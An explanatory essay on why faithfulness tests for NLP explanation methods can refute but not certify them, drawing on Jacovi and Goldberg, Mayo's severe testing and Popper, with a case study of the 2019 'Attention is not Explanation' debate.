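# Why faithfulness tests can refute an explanation method but not certify it

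## What a faithfulness test is and why there is no ground truth

Language models use billions of numerical weights to turn text into an output, and this computation doesn't come with a list of reasons for the result. Someone who uses a model to check facts or sort loan applications still needs some idea of what its answer was based on. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model's output and produce an account of how the model arrived at it. Because this account can be wrong, researchers try to detect errors with faithfulness tests, which check for some property that an accurate account should have. They use these tests both to discredit explanation methods and to vouch for them, but the tests are much better suited to discrediting them.

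### One review, three explanations

A lot of this research uses film reviews because the task is simple. The model reads a review and classes it as positive or negative. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave this task to OpenAI's ChatGPT. One review praised a film for its "rare combination of entertainment and education". ChatGPT classed it as positive with a confidence of 1.0. As instructed, it also scored each word between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). "Entertainment" and "education" got 0.75, "offers" and "rare" got 0.5, and everything else got zero.

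A list of scores like this is a heatmap, so called because researchers usually display it by colouring the words. (Papers also use the names feature attribution and saliency map.) Asking the model for the scores is unusual. More often a separate procedure computes them, and the simplest one, occlusion, just deletes one word at a time. If *f(x)* is the classifier's confidence that review *x* is positive, the score of a word *w* is

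*f(x) − f(x without w)*.

Other procedures delete random groups of words and fit a regression to the results, or calculate how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly.

A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary language, and usually the model itself writes it. An invented example for the review above is "This is positive because it credits the film with being both fun and instructive." ChatGPT produces such explanations without being asked. When Huang and colleagues asked it only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive, it said yes and cited phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate" as signs of admiration.

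A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. For the same review, it might read (this example is also invented): "The writer calls the combination rare. That could be a complaint about other films, but audiences want both of the things combined here, so it is praise. Positive." This looks much like a free-text explanation, but the order of generation is different, as Sun (2026) shows with probabilities in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. With a chain of thought, the model first draws the reasoning *r* from *p(r | x)* and then the answer *y* from *p(y | x, r)*. With an explanation added afterwards, it draws *y* from *p(y | x)* and then the explanation *z* from *p(z | x, y)*. So an explanation written afterwards could not have influenced the answer, while a chain of thought could have, though it may not have done so.

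An explanation method produces a new explanation for each input. Occlusion, for example, is a method, and the scores it gives for one review and one classifier are an explanation. A method may do well on some reviews and badly on others, or work for film reviews but fail on question answering.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give the two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody, since nobody could understand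 it. If people were asked which words they would use to decide, and their answer were presented as the explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

An explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of what the prediction was based on. The same problem arises in US lending, where lenders must state their principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that an unfaithful explanation would let a lender give an innocuous reason when the real one was, say, the applicant's race.

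### Why nobody can look up the answer

There is no ground truth to check an explanation against, meaning no independent record of the model's actual reasoning. Another of Huang and colleagues' reviews, which praised a film's "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", shows why this matters. When the instructions had ChatGPT score the words before giving its verdict, "conflicted" got −0.5. When they had it give the verdict first, "conflicted" got 0.8. One or both heatmaps may be wrong. Both may also be right, because, as Huang and colleagues warn, a model under different instructions is in effect a different model. Without a record of how the word affected the model in each case, we can't tell which of these is true.

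Anyone who runs a model with public weights can save every number it computes on the way to an answer. But those numbers, like the printout in Lyu and colleagues' example, aren't expressed as words and reasons. An explanation method is supposed to make that translation. Progress in models hasn't changed this. Sun's July 2026 thesis still has no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning.

Could people stand in for the missing record? Jacovi and Goldberg think not, and their argument is short. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. What they can judge is whether it sounds right, which is plausibility. This happens easily, even to specialists. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show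 a negative review containing the words "very little positive". Their own method highlights the whole phrase, while rival methods tend to pick out "positive" or a word near it. The first heatmap looks better, and it looks better because the reader knows how English works. A classifier that had really latched on to the single word would deserve the worse-looking heatmap. (Huang and Chan don't rest their case on such examples; they also run tests of the kind described below.)

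Measuring whether explanations *help* people doesn't solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out gold labels, the human-supplied correct answers for a task. An explanation method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a correct answer reflects what the model *should* have done. The same problem applies to more detailed human labels, in which annotators mark the words that support the answer. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected such labels for seven tasks, including the classification of 2,000 film reviews. The film-review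 annotators agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their labels give a heatmap something definite to match, but those labels describe the reviews rather than the model. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the annotators as a measure of plausibility, and say it does not establish that a model relied on the marked words.

Models do rely on other things. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on RACE, a large collection of multiple-choice reading comprehension items that each have a passage, a question and several options. The trained model chose the right option 65.7% of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of the items. It kept 68.4% of its correct answers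 and 55.4% of its wrong ones. For most of the unchanged answers, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1.

Any annotator would mark the question as important, since without it there is nothing to answer. But the model evidently didn't need the question for a large share of these items. On those items, a heatmap that gave the question almost no weight could be quite accurate about the model and still score badly against the annotators.

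The experiment shows that the model could reach the same answer without the question, which falls a little short of showing that it ignored the question when it was there. Answering without the question can also involve sensible reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve newer models only the answer options. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. In their reasoning text, the models sometimes picked the odd one out, but they also recalled facts, eliminated false options and guessed what the question must have been. This evidence is only as reliable as the chains of thought are faithful, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as tentative. Whether the model reasoned sensibly or used a shortcut, what it used can differ from what a human annotator would mark. The two also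 differed for the film-review classifier in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), which relied on the names of actors.

Ju and colleagues still give human labels a small role. Occlusion and most similar methods don't use the annotators' marks, so if their heatmaps match those marks anyway, that is some evidence that they reflect something real in the model. A mismatch doesn't show whether the heatmap or the model is at fault. Lyu and colleagues describe the same problem with a heatmap that favours "the" and "a" over "awesome". The heatmap may be unfaithful, or the classifier may really rely on "the" and "a".

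### The parts of a test

Researchers have no record to compare an explanation against, so they test it indirectly. They start from a property they expect a faithful explanation to have, change something in the input or the model, measure what happens, and compare the result with a passing threshold.

DeYoung and colleagues' test of comprehensiveness is a good one to walk through. The expected property is that the highlighted words matter to the verdict. The change is to delete them. The measurement is the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer:

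*comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)*.

Take "entertainment" and "education" out of the review above, and suppose that ChatGPT's confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The explanation then scores 0.4. A companion test, sufficiency, keeps *only* the highlighted words and measures how much confidence goes missing, so that a small number is good:

*sufficiency = f(x) − f(highlighted words alone)*.

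Other forms of explanation need other tests. A free-text explanation, for example, is not part of the review, so researchers cannot test it by deleting it. The table gives four common designs with example thresholds, though researchers set their own.

| Explanation | Expected property | Change | Measurement | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The top-scoring words matter to the verdict | Delete those words | Drop in the model's confidence | A larger drop than for random words |
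| Heatmap | The scores depend on what the model has learned | Replace the model's weights with random numbers | Similarity of the old and new heatmaps | Low similarity |
| Free-text explanation | It mentions whatever tipped the answer | Insert a word that changes the answer | Whether the explanation mentions that word | A mention in most cases |
| Chain of thought | The answer depends on the reasoning text | Cut the text short or put errors in it | How often the answer changes | Changes in a large share of cases |

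Choosing the property to test takes care because a set of highlighted words can be read in more than one way. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it could mean "the verdict depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the verdict". For example, an explanation might highlight only "superb" in the review "a superb, moving film". If the model sees only that word, its verdict is still positive, so the explanation does well on sufficiency. If the word is deleted, the verdict also stays positive, because "moving" is enough by itself, so the explanation does badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also find that eight published measures, including these two, differ only in which altered inputs they use, how they judge the model's response to each, and how they combine the results.

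That analysis yields a score, but the formula doesn't set a threshold for a good one. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, with the word scores given first, ChatGPT's heatmaps averaged 0.19 on comprehensiveness over 100 reviews. LIME, a widely used method that deletes random groups of words, averaged 0.17, and occlusion averaged 0.15. ChatGPT's heatmaps came out slightly ahead on this measure, but whether 0.19 is good depends on the threshold one chooses. Some researchers only require a method to beat its rivals, and others compare it against heatmaps made of random numbers. Lyu and colleagues surveyed more than 110 explanation methods and found no consensus on how to measure faithfulness, let alone on how much of it is enough.

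## Why a failed test counts against a method and a passed test does not prove it

Even if researchers agreed on a test and a passing threshold, a failure would logically be stronger evidence than a pass. Let P be the property that the test checks.

1. If an explanation method is faithful, its explanations have P.
2. So if a method's explanations lack P, the method is not faithful.
3. Some unfaithful methods also produce explanations that have P.
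4. So if a method's explanations have P, the method may be faithful or unfaithful.

The same goes for whales. Living in water is a necessary condition for being a whale, so an animal that lives in the desert is not one. But living in the sea doesn't prove that an animal is a whale, because herring live there too.

It can be very easy for an unfaithful method to have P. Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the published tests by the assumptions behind them. One of these is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, similar reviews with the same verdict should get similar explanations, and different verdicts should get different ones. Now imagine a procedure that highlights the first word of every review the model calls positive and the last word of every review it calls negative. Leaving aside one-word reviews, this procedure has the property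 on every review anyone could write. It is also useless, because it draws on nothing about the model except the verdict. (Real methods can have the same trouble: according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a description of a model's internal state can be good enough to reconstruct that state from and still be false.)

Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that a researcher can disprove a method's faithfulness with one suitable case, such as two similar reviews with the same verdict and clashing heatmaps, but would have to check a very large number of cases, or even the entire input space, to prove it. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ different strings of twenty words. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are far too many to check. Even if a researcher could check them all, the first-word, last-word procedure would pass every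 time, so testing more reviews doesn't solve the herring problem.

Explanation methods are so easy to disprove that doing so can be uninformative. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that there will always be some inputs on which it departs from the model's reasoning, so anyone who searches long enough will find one. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think it unproductive to keep showing that one method after another is not strictly faithful.

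I think the lesson is to be clear about which claim a failure refutes.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a method is faithful on every input, but there was little reason to believe that claim. Refuting a more modest claim takes more violations. If the claim is that the method violates P on at most 5% of film reviews, a sample of 300 reviews should contain about 15 violations or fewer. One violation would be consistent with that claim, but forty would be strong evidence against it.

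### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test doesn't prove that a method is faithful, but it might make faithfulness more likely. How much more likely depends on the test's false-pass rate, which is how often unfaithful methods pass.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 explanation methods are faithful, and a test passes 95% of those, or 285. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter.) If the test's false-pass rate is 60%, 420 of the 700 unfaithful methods also pass. Only 285 of the 705 passing methods are then faithful, so a pass raises the chance that a method is faithful from 30% to about 40%. If the false-pass rate is 5%, only 35 unfaithful methods pass, and a pass raises the chance to 285 in 320, or about 89%.

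With the 60% false-pass rate, 15 faithful methods and 280 unfaithful ones fail. A failure therefore lowers the chance that a method is faithful from 30% to 15 in 295, or about 5%.

| False-pass rate | Chance the method is faithful after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 2% |
| 30% | 58% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% | 18% |

From the first row to the third, the chance that a method is faithful drops by more than half after a pass, but stays at 5% or less after a failure. Someone who doesn't know whether the false-pass rate is 5% or 60% can therefore act on a failure, but can't tell how much weight to give a pass. A failure becomes uninformative only when nearly every method passes. At a false-pass rate of 95%, faithful and unfaithful methods pass equally often, so either result leaves the chance at 30%.

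People will disagree about the starting figure of 30%. It helps to write the calculation in odds:

*odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of faithful methods ÷ false-pass rate)*.

The test contributes only the ratio in brackets, which is about 1.6 for a false-pass rate of 60% and 19 for a rate of 5%. A sceptic who gives the method a 10% chance of being faithful before the test would raise that to 15% after a pass in the first case and 68% in the second.

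### Nobody knows the false-pass rate

Measuring a test's false-pass rate requires running it on methods known to be unfaithful and counting how many pass. But without ground truth, there is no general way to tell which methods are unfaithful.

Researchers can make bad explanations on purpose, for instance by highlighting words at random, and count how often they pass the test. This gives a false-pass rate for random highlighting, but the unfaithful methods that people propose may be much harder to catch. It is better to use a known-answer model, which researchers train or edit so that they know in advance some of what its outputs depend on, though the false-pass rate they measure on it may not carry over to ordinary models.

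The rate also depends on how a method came to be tested. If developers adjust their method until it passes, it will pass whether or not it is faithful. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo describes a medical example in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that promised each of them a cancer treatment chosen by a prediction model. A student later revealed that the developers had thrown out over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers elsewhere applied the same approach but kept the test data separate, its predictions were no better than chance. Mayo writes that the model's good results had been "practically guaranteed" and calls such results "bad evidence, no test".

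Whether several mediocre tests can make up for the lack of one good one depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a method passes five tests, each with a false-pass rate of 60%. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that the method is faithful rises from 30% to 81%. But if the unfaithful methods that pass the first test also pass the other four, the first pass raises the chance to 40% and the rest add nothing. Five tests that all work by deleting words probably miss some of the same unfaithful methods. How many is hard to establish, again because nobody has a list of unfaithful methods to try the tests on.

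### What 300 passes in a row establish

Most tests run on many inputs, and a long run of passes looks impressive. It does establish something. Suppose a researcher draws 300 film reviews at random and finds no violation of P in any of them. If the true violation rate is *v*, the probability of this result is

*(1 − v)³⁰⁰*.

This equals 5% when *v* is just under 1%, so with 95% confidence, the method violates P on fewer than about 1% of such reviews. In general, zero violations in *n* cases give a 95% upper limit on *v* of about 3/*n*, if *n* is more than about 30.

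Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a bad reaction, but warns that the absence of reactions doesn't show that a drug is harmless. It also matters how thoroughly the doctors looked. A trial that never measured blood pressure cannot rule out an effect on blood pressure, however many patients took part.

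For explanation methods, the limit applies to one property and one source of inputs. Finding no violations in 300 film reviews doesn't limit the violation rate on loan applications, or on reviews written to confuse the classifier. Even on ordinary film reviews, a rate just under 1% would allow almost 10,000 violations in a million explanations. The limit is also on violations of P, which need not be the same as unfaithful explanations. The procedure that highlights first and last words would also produce no violations in 300 reviews, so the same 1% limit would apply to it.

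### Whether a pass supports anything at all

The calculations above assume that a pass can count in a method's favour. Karl Popper would have objected. He held that no amount of evidence can verify a universal law, while a single genuine counterexample refutes it. On his view, according to *The Encyclopedia of Clinical Psychology* (2015), confirmation is infeasible and pointless. Scientists instead propose bold theories and try to refute them. A theory that survives is "corroborated", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, scientists may keep it provisionally as the best available. But as Mayo points out, Popper admitted that corroboration is at most a report on past successes and gives little warrant for future reliability.

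The strict view that passing tests gives no reason to trust a method is hard to accept for anyone who has to use an explanation. It implies that even if a heatmap method has passed twenty difficult tests, a rejected loan applicant has no reason to trust the heatmap for their own application. This view is consistent, but it leaves little reason to run the tests except to eliminate methods.

Popper's demand for risky predictions is easier to use. Leavitt and Morcos applied it to research on the insides of neural networks in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They start with the hypothesis that neurons which respond to particular features are the "foundation" of how a network functions, and reject it as too vague to test. A second version, that such neurons exist, could turn out false, but it is a poor test because the neurons might exist without being important to the network.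 Their strongest version predicts that switching off the neurons that respond to curves will reduce the network's accuracy on round objects, and by more for neurons that respond more selectively. This prediction would probably fail if those neurons did nothing.

Bayesians treat evidence as raising or lowering the probability of a claim, so for them a passed test can count in a method's favour. Hawthorne explains in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that evidence favours a hypothesis over an alternative when it is more likely under that hypothesis. The calculation with 1,000 methods follows this approach. If unfaithful methods pass as often as faithful ones, a pass does not change the probability that a method is faithful.

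Mayo also treats a pass as evidence, but for a different reason. *Severe Testing* (2025) sets two requirements for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have had a high probability of doing worse on the test if it were false. If both hold, the claim has passed a severe test. In the invented example, when the false-pass rate is 60%, an unfaithful method has a 40% chance of failing, so the test is not severe. When the rate is 5%, the chance of failing rises to 95%.

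Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, so it doesn't require a starting probability. A Bayesian who gave a method a 1% chance of being faithful would raise this to only 16% after it passed the test with the 5% false-pass rate. Mayo would judge the method to have done equally well whatever probability anyone had given it beforehand.

One of Mayo's two complaints about certain Bayesian tests is that they can compare a claim with too few alternatives. Seeing one white swan, for example, rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white over it as strongly as any comparison can. But it hardly tests the figure of 90%. Tests of heatmaps can have the same flaw, since some researchers only require a method to beat heatmaps made of random numbers. A method that highlights emotional adjectives and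 ignores the model completely would probably beat random numbers on film reviews, because most classifiers use emotional adjectives. Beating random numbers is good evidence that a heatmap isn't random, but it could still be unfaithful in many other ways.

In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo adds that it is wrong to call a test severe in itself, since severity always concerns a particular claim. Suppose that in a faithfulness test on 300 reviews, deleting the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence far more than deleting random words does. This is a severe test of the claim that the model's confidence is sensitive to the deletion of those words, but it may be a very weak test of the claim that the heatmap reflects how the model reached its verdicts. A paper can report the pass accurately and still be wrong to treat it as strong evidence for the second claim.

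Bayesians and Mayo disagree about what probability is for, but both would want to know how often an unfaithful method passes the test. Popper's idea of risky predictions leads to the same question, since a prediction isn't risky if it would come true whether or not the theory is right.

### What a failure refutes

Failures need a qualification too, because step 1 of the argument, that a faithful method's explanations have P, may be false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. His example was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several assumptions about the forces acting on the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's measurements showed that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this result showed there was an error in Newton's system,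 but not whether the error was the projectiles or one of the assumptions about the forces.

A failed faithfulness test likewise shows that either the method is unfaithful or at least one of the background assumptions connecting faithfulness to P is false. Some of these assumptions are doubtful. Deletion tests often rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They list it because researchers use it, not necessarily because they endorse it. The assumption fails for "a superb, moving film" if either adjective is enough for a positive verdict. Deleting "superb" then leaves the verdict unchanged, even if the model did use the word.

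Another assumption on their list is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But one child may know that six sevens are 42, while another adds up the sevens. A method that explained their answers differently would fail a test built on this assumption, and would be right to. (Researchers who tested attention weights disagreed over assumptions like these.)

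Free-text explanations have the same problem. One test inserts a word that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, report a limitation that the test's designers acknowledge. The new word may shift the model's focus to another part of the input, and the model may then base its answer on that part. An explanation that cites that part but not the new word could be accurate.

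Such doubts make a failure weaker evidence against a method. If the background assumption is so unreliable that only 70% of faithful methods pass, instead of 95%, and the false-pass rate stays at 60%, then 90 faithful methods fail along with 280 unfaithful ones. A failure lowers the chance that a method is faithful from 30% to only 24%, compared with 5% before.

A determined defender might explain away every failure this way, and scientists do protect good theories like this. Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's physics to predict where they would find Neptune, and they were right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that nobody would have given up Newton's physics if they had been wrong. They would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. Popper eventually accepted that scientists may revise their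 background assumptions, but not solely to save the theory.

Such excuses need to be tested separately. Mayo gives the example of kuru, a fatal brain disease. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the material of genes, but the agent behind kuru seemed to be pure protein. Stanley Prusiner, who studied such agents, at first suspected a mistake in his own work. But treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria, such as boiling and ultraviolet light, left the agent intact, while substances that destroy proteins disabled it. These results made it unreasonable to keep blaming the laboratory work.

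A researcher can do something similar with the film review. If "moving" is the reason that deleting "superb" had no effect, then deleting both words should lower the model's confidence. If it does, the failed test is poor evidence against the heatmap. If the confidence stays high, "moving" doesn't explain the result, and the failed test counts against the heatmap again. Some background assumptions are harder to check, but this check takes only a few more runs of the model, whereas measuring a false-pass rate requires explanations that researchers already know to be unfaithful.

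### Evidence, but not certification

A pass can therefore be evidence that a method is faithful, and the lower the false-pass rate, the stronger the evidence. Certifying the method would mean treating the question as settled, which even a very good test doesn't justify. With the 5% false-pass rate, 35 of the 320 methods that pass, or about one in nine, are unfaithful, and the test result doesn't distinguish them from the faithful ones.

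To raise the chance that a passing method is faithful from 89% to 99%, the false-pass rate would have to be about 0.4%. By the 3/*n* rule, to establish a rate that low, researchers would need to test a random sample of about 730 methods already known to be unfaithful, and all of them would have to fail. Lyu and colleagues' survey covered little more than 110 methods, including both faithful and unfaithful ones.

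## Attention weights: a failed test whose verdict was disputed

In 2019, attention weights failed two faithfulness tests, and researchers still disagree about what the failures showed. The weights came from text classifiers that turned each word of a review into a vector (a list of numbers). An attention mechanism gave each vector a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model classified the review using the weighted average of the vectors. If "waste" had a weight of 0.6, it seemed natural to say that the model had classified the review as negative mainly because of that word.

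In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) cited several papers that treated attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions, including one of Wallace's own. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this idea. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs.

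### The two tests

Jain and Wallace used two other measures of importance, occlusion and the gradient. The gradient is how fast the output changes when a word's numbers change slightly. They compared word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Their datasets included film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and question answering.

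On the longer film reviews, from IMDb, τ averaged about 0.44 between attention and gradients and 0.34 between attention and occlusion. Attention therefore agreed with the other measures on the order of roughly 72% and 67% of word pairs, when chance would give 50%. On one question-answering task, τ was about zero. Gradients and occlusion agreed with each other better than either did with attention, with τ higher by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

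For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and the text fixed and changed only the attention weights. One negative review contained the words "what a waste of time". The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a lot of attention on "waste". They found weights that shifted attention to "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

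For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. The main exception was discharge summaries from patients the model classified as diabetic. For these, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words indicated the diagnosis.

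The arithmetic of a two-way classifier helps explain why the search succeeds so often:

*output = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)*.

Here αᵢ is the weight of word *i*, *s*ᵢ is the last layer's score for that word's vector, and σ converts the total to a probability. The output depends only on the weighted average of the scores, so if "waste" and "was" both had a score of −4.6 (an invented figure), moving all the weight from one to the other would leave the output at 0.01. A word like "was" can have such a negative score because these classifiers compute each word's vector from the whole review, so the vector for "was" can carry information about "waste". Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with gradients in simpler models without this mixing, with a τ of about 0.67 on the same film reviews.

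### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but not the second. In a trained model, a component trained together with the rest of the network computes the weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and set the weights by hand, separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and only had to keep one output unchanged. Its success was therefore unsurprising. Jain and Wallace also hadn't shown that any single model would produce all these alternative patterns.

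Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention by training versions in which every word had the same weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing attention would be expected to have little effect when attention does so little, so they dropped the two news datasets. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

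On the remaining datasets, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words:

*loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention*.

A larger λ pushes the imitator's attention further from that of the model it imitates. The table shows the average gap between the two models' predictions for imitators with no push, for those with a moderate push (an attention divergence of 0.41 to 0.51), and for those whose attention ended up most different (0.65 to 0.69).

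| Task | Gap, no push | Gap, moderate push | Gap, most different | F1, no push → most different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.906 → 0.885 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.816 → 0.811 |
| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.069 | 0.779 → 0.643 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.936 → 0.872 |

So a model can have quite different attention weights and still make almost the same predictions on all four tasks. Making the weights as different as possible changes the predictions very little on single sentences from film reviews, but a lot on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they thought the text-by-text search had made it look much easier than it is.

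*Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint retrospective by one researcher from each side, gives two interpretations of a curve on which the gap rises quickly. The rise could mean that attention is hard to manipulate, which supports faithfulness. But the gap is still small in absolute terms, and attention also varies a lot between models that differ only in their random starting point, which counts against faithfulness.

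Wiegreffe and Pinter had one more argument for attention. They gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those of a model trained to imitate the original. They concluded that the original weights had captured something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but the result is weak evidence of faithfulness. Weights based on human annotators' marks would probably help the simple classifier too, even though the annotators know nothing about the model.

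### One observation, two verdicts

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two of the background assumptions they list. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

The model outputs 0.01 for the "waste of time" review whether its attention is on "waste" or on "was". Jain and Wallace assume that if the input and output are the same, the reasoning is too. Under that assumption, attention gives two different heatmaps for the same reasoning, so it isn't faithful.

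Under Wiegreffe and Pinter's assumption, a refutation requires two models that make the same predictions but get different heatmaps. Jain and Wallace inserted the weights on "was" for one review, and perhaps no trained attention mechanism would ever produce them. Those weights don't belong to a second model, so under this assumption they refute nothing. The IMDb imitator, however, is a real model with nearly the same predictions and clearly different attention. By their own assumption, Wiegreffe and Pinter found better evidence against attention than Jain and Wallace had.

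But that evidence holds only if the assumption is true. The imitator was trained to attend to other words, so it may have learned to reason differently, in which case its heatmaps should be different.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that a faithful explanation has to be the only one, arguing that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Jain and Wallace had already accepted that several explanations might be plausible, but thought that the model should then highlight all of them. In the retrospective, Jain's side argues that there can be several valid causes, but that it's unclear whether attention reveals which one the model used.

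### When the reasoning really has changed

Ju and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. To discredit a heatmap method, researchers often make small changes to a text, such as swapping in synonyms, until they find a version with the same prediction but a very different heatmap. They then blame the method for the difference. But the model may have reached the same prediction in a different way, and a faithful heatmap would have to reflect that.

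The same prediction is poor evidence of the same reasoning, especially when there are only two possible predictions. Suppose a classifier ignores the review and flips a coin. Its verdicts on two versions of a review are equally likely to be positive and positive, positive and negative, negative and positive, or negative and negative. They match in two cases out of four, although no reasoning connects them. If the coin is biased and comes up positive with probability *p*, the chance of a match is

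*p² + (1 − p)²*,

which is never less than a half. A researcher who tries ten altered versions with a fair coin has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that keeps the original verdict.

Jain and Wallace required the output to stay within 0.01 of the original, not just the verdict to match. This would be a strict requirement if outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if a classifier is so confident that its outputs are all above 0.99 or below 0.01, any two outputs with the same verdict are within 0.01 of each other, and random reasoning would again meet the requirement about half the time.

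Ju and colleagues also showed that a model's reasoning can change in this way. They built a two-part classifier for sentences from film reviews. The first part picks out about 20% of the words, and the second classifies the sentence from those words alone, so researchers can see which words it used. Then they searched for altered sentences that kept the same classification but changed the words picked. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of sentences had a version in which the classifier used none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%. Because this was a deliberate search on an unusual model, it doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers do this. But if a heatmap method got a lower score for reporting such a change, it would be losing marks for a correct explanation.

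The objection applies even more directly to attention, because the weights are part of the computation. When Jain and Wallace moved weight from "waste" to "was", the altered model based its output on a different average, and the new heatmap showed this correctly. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues report in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022) that Ju and colleagues dismissed the manipulation as meaningless, arguing that the result no longer counts as a trained model.

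### What the failed tests refuted

The correlation test, which both sides had accepted, turned out to be the weaker one. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five newer heatmap methods and found that the other methods often disagreed among themselves as well. For the DistilBERT model on IMDb reviews, the τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, was only 0.11. If low agreement were enough to disqualify attention, it would disqualify most of the other methods too. Neely and colleagues recommend abandoning the test. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned that the other measures were not ground truth.

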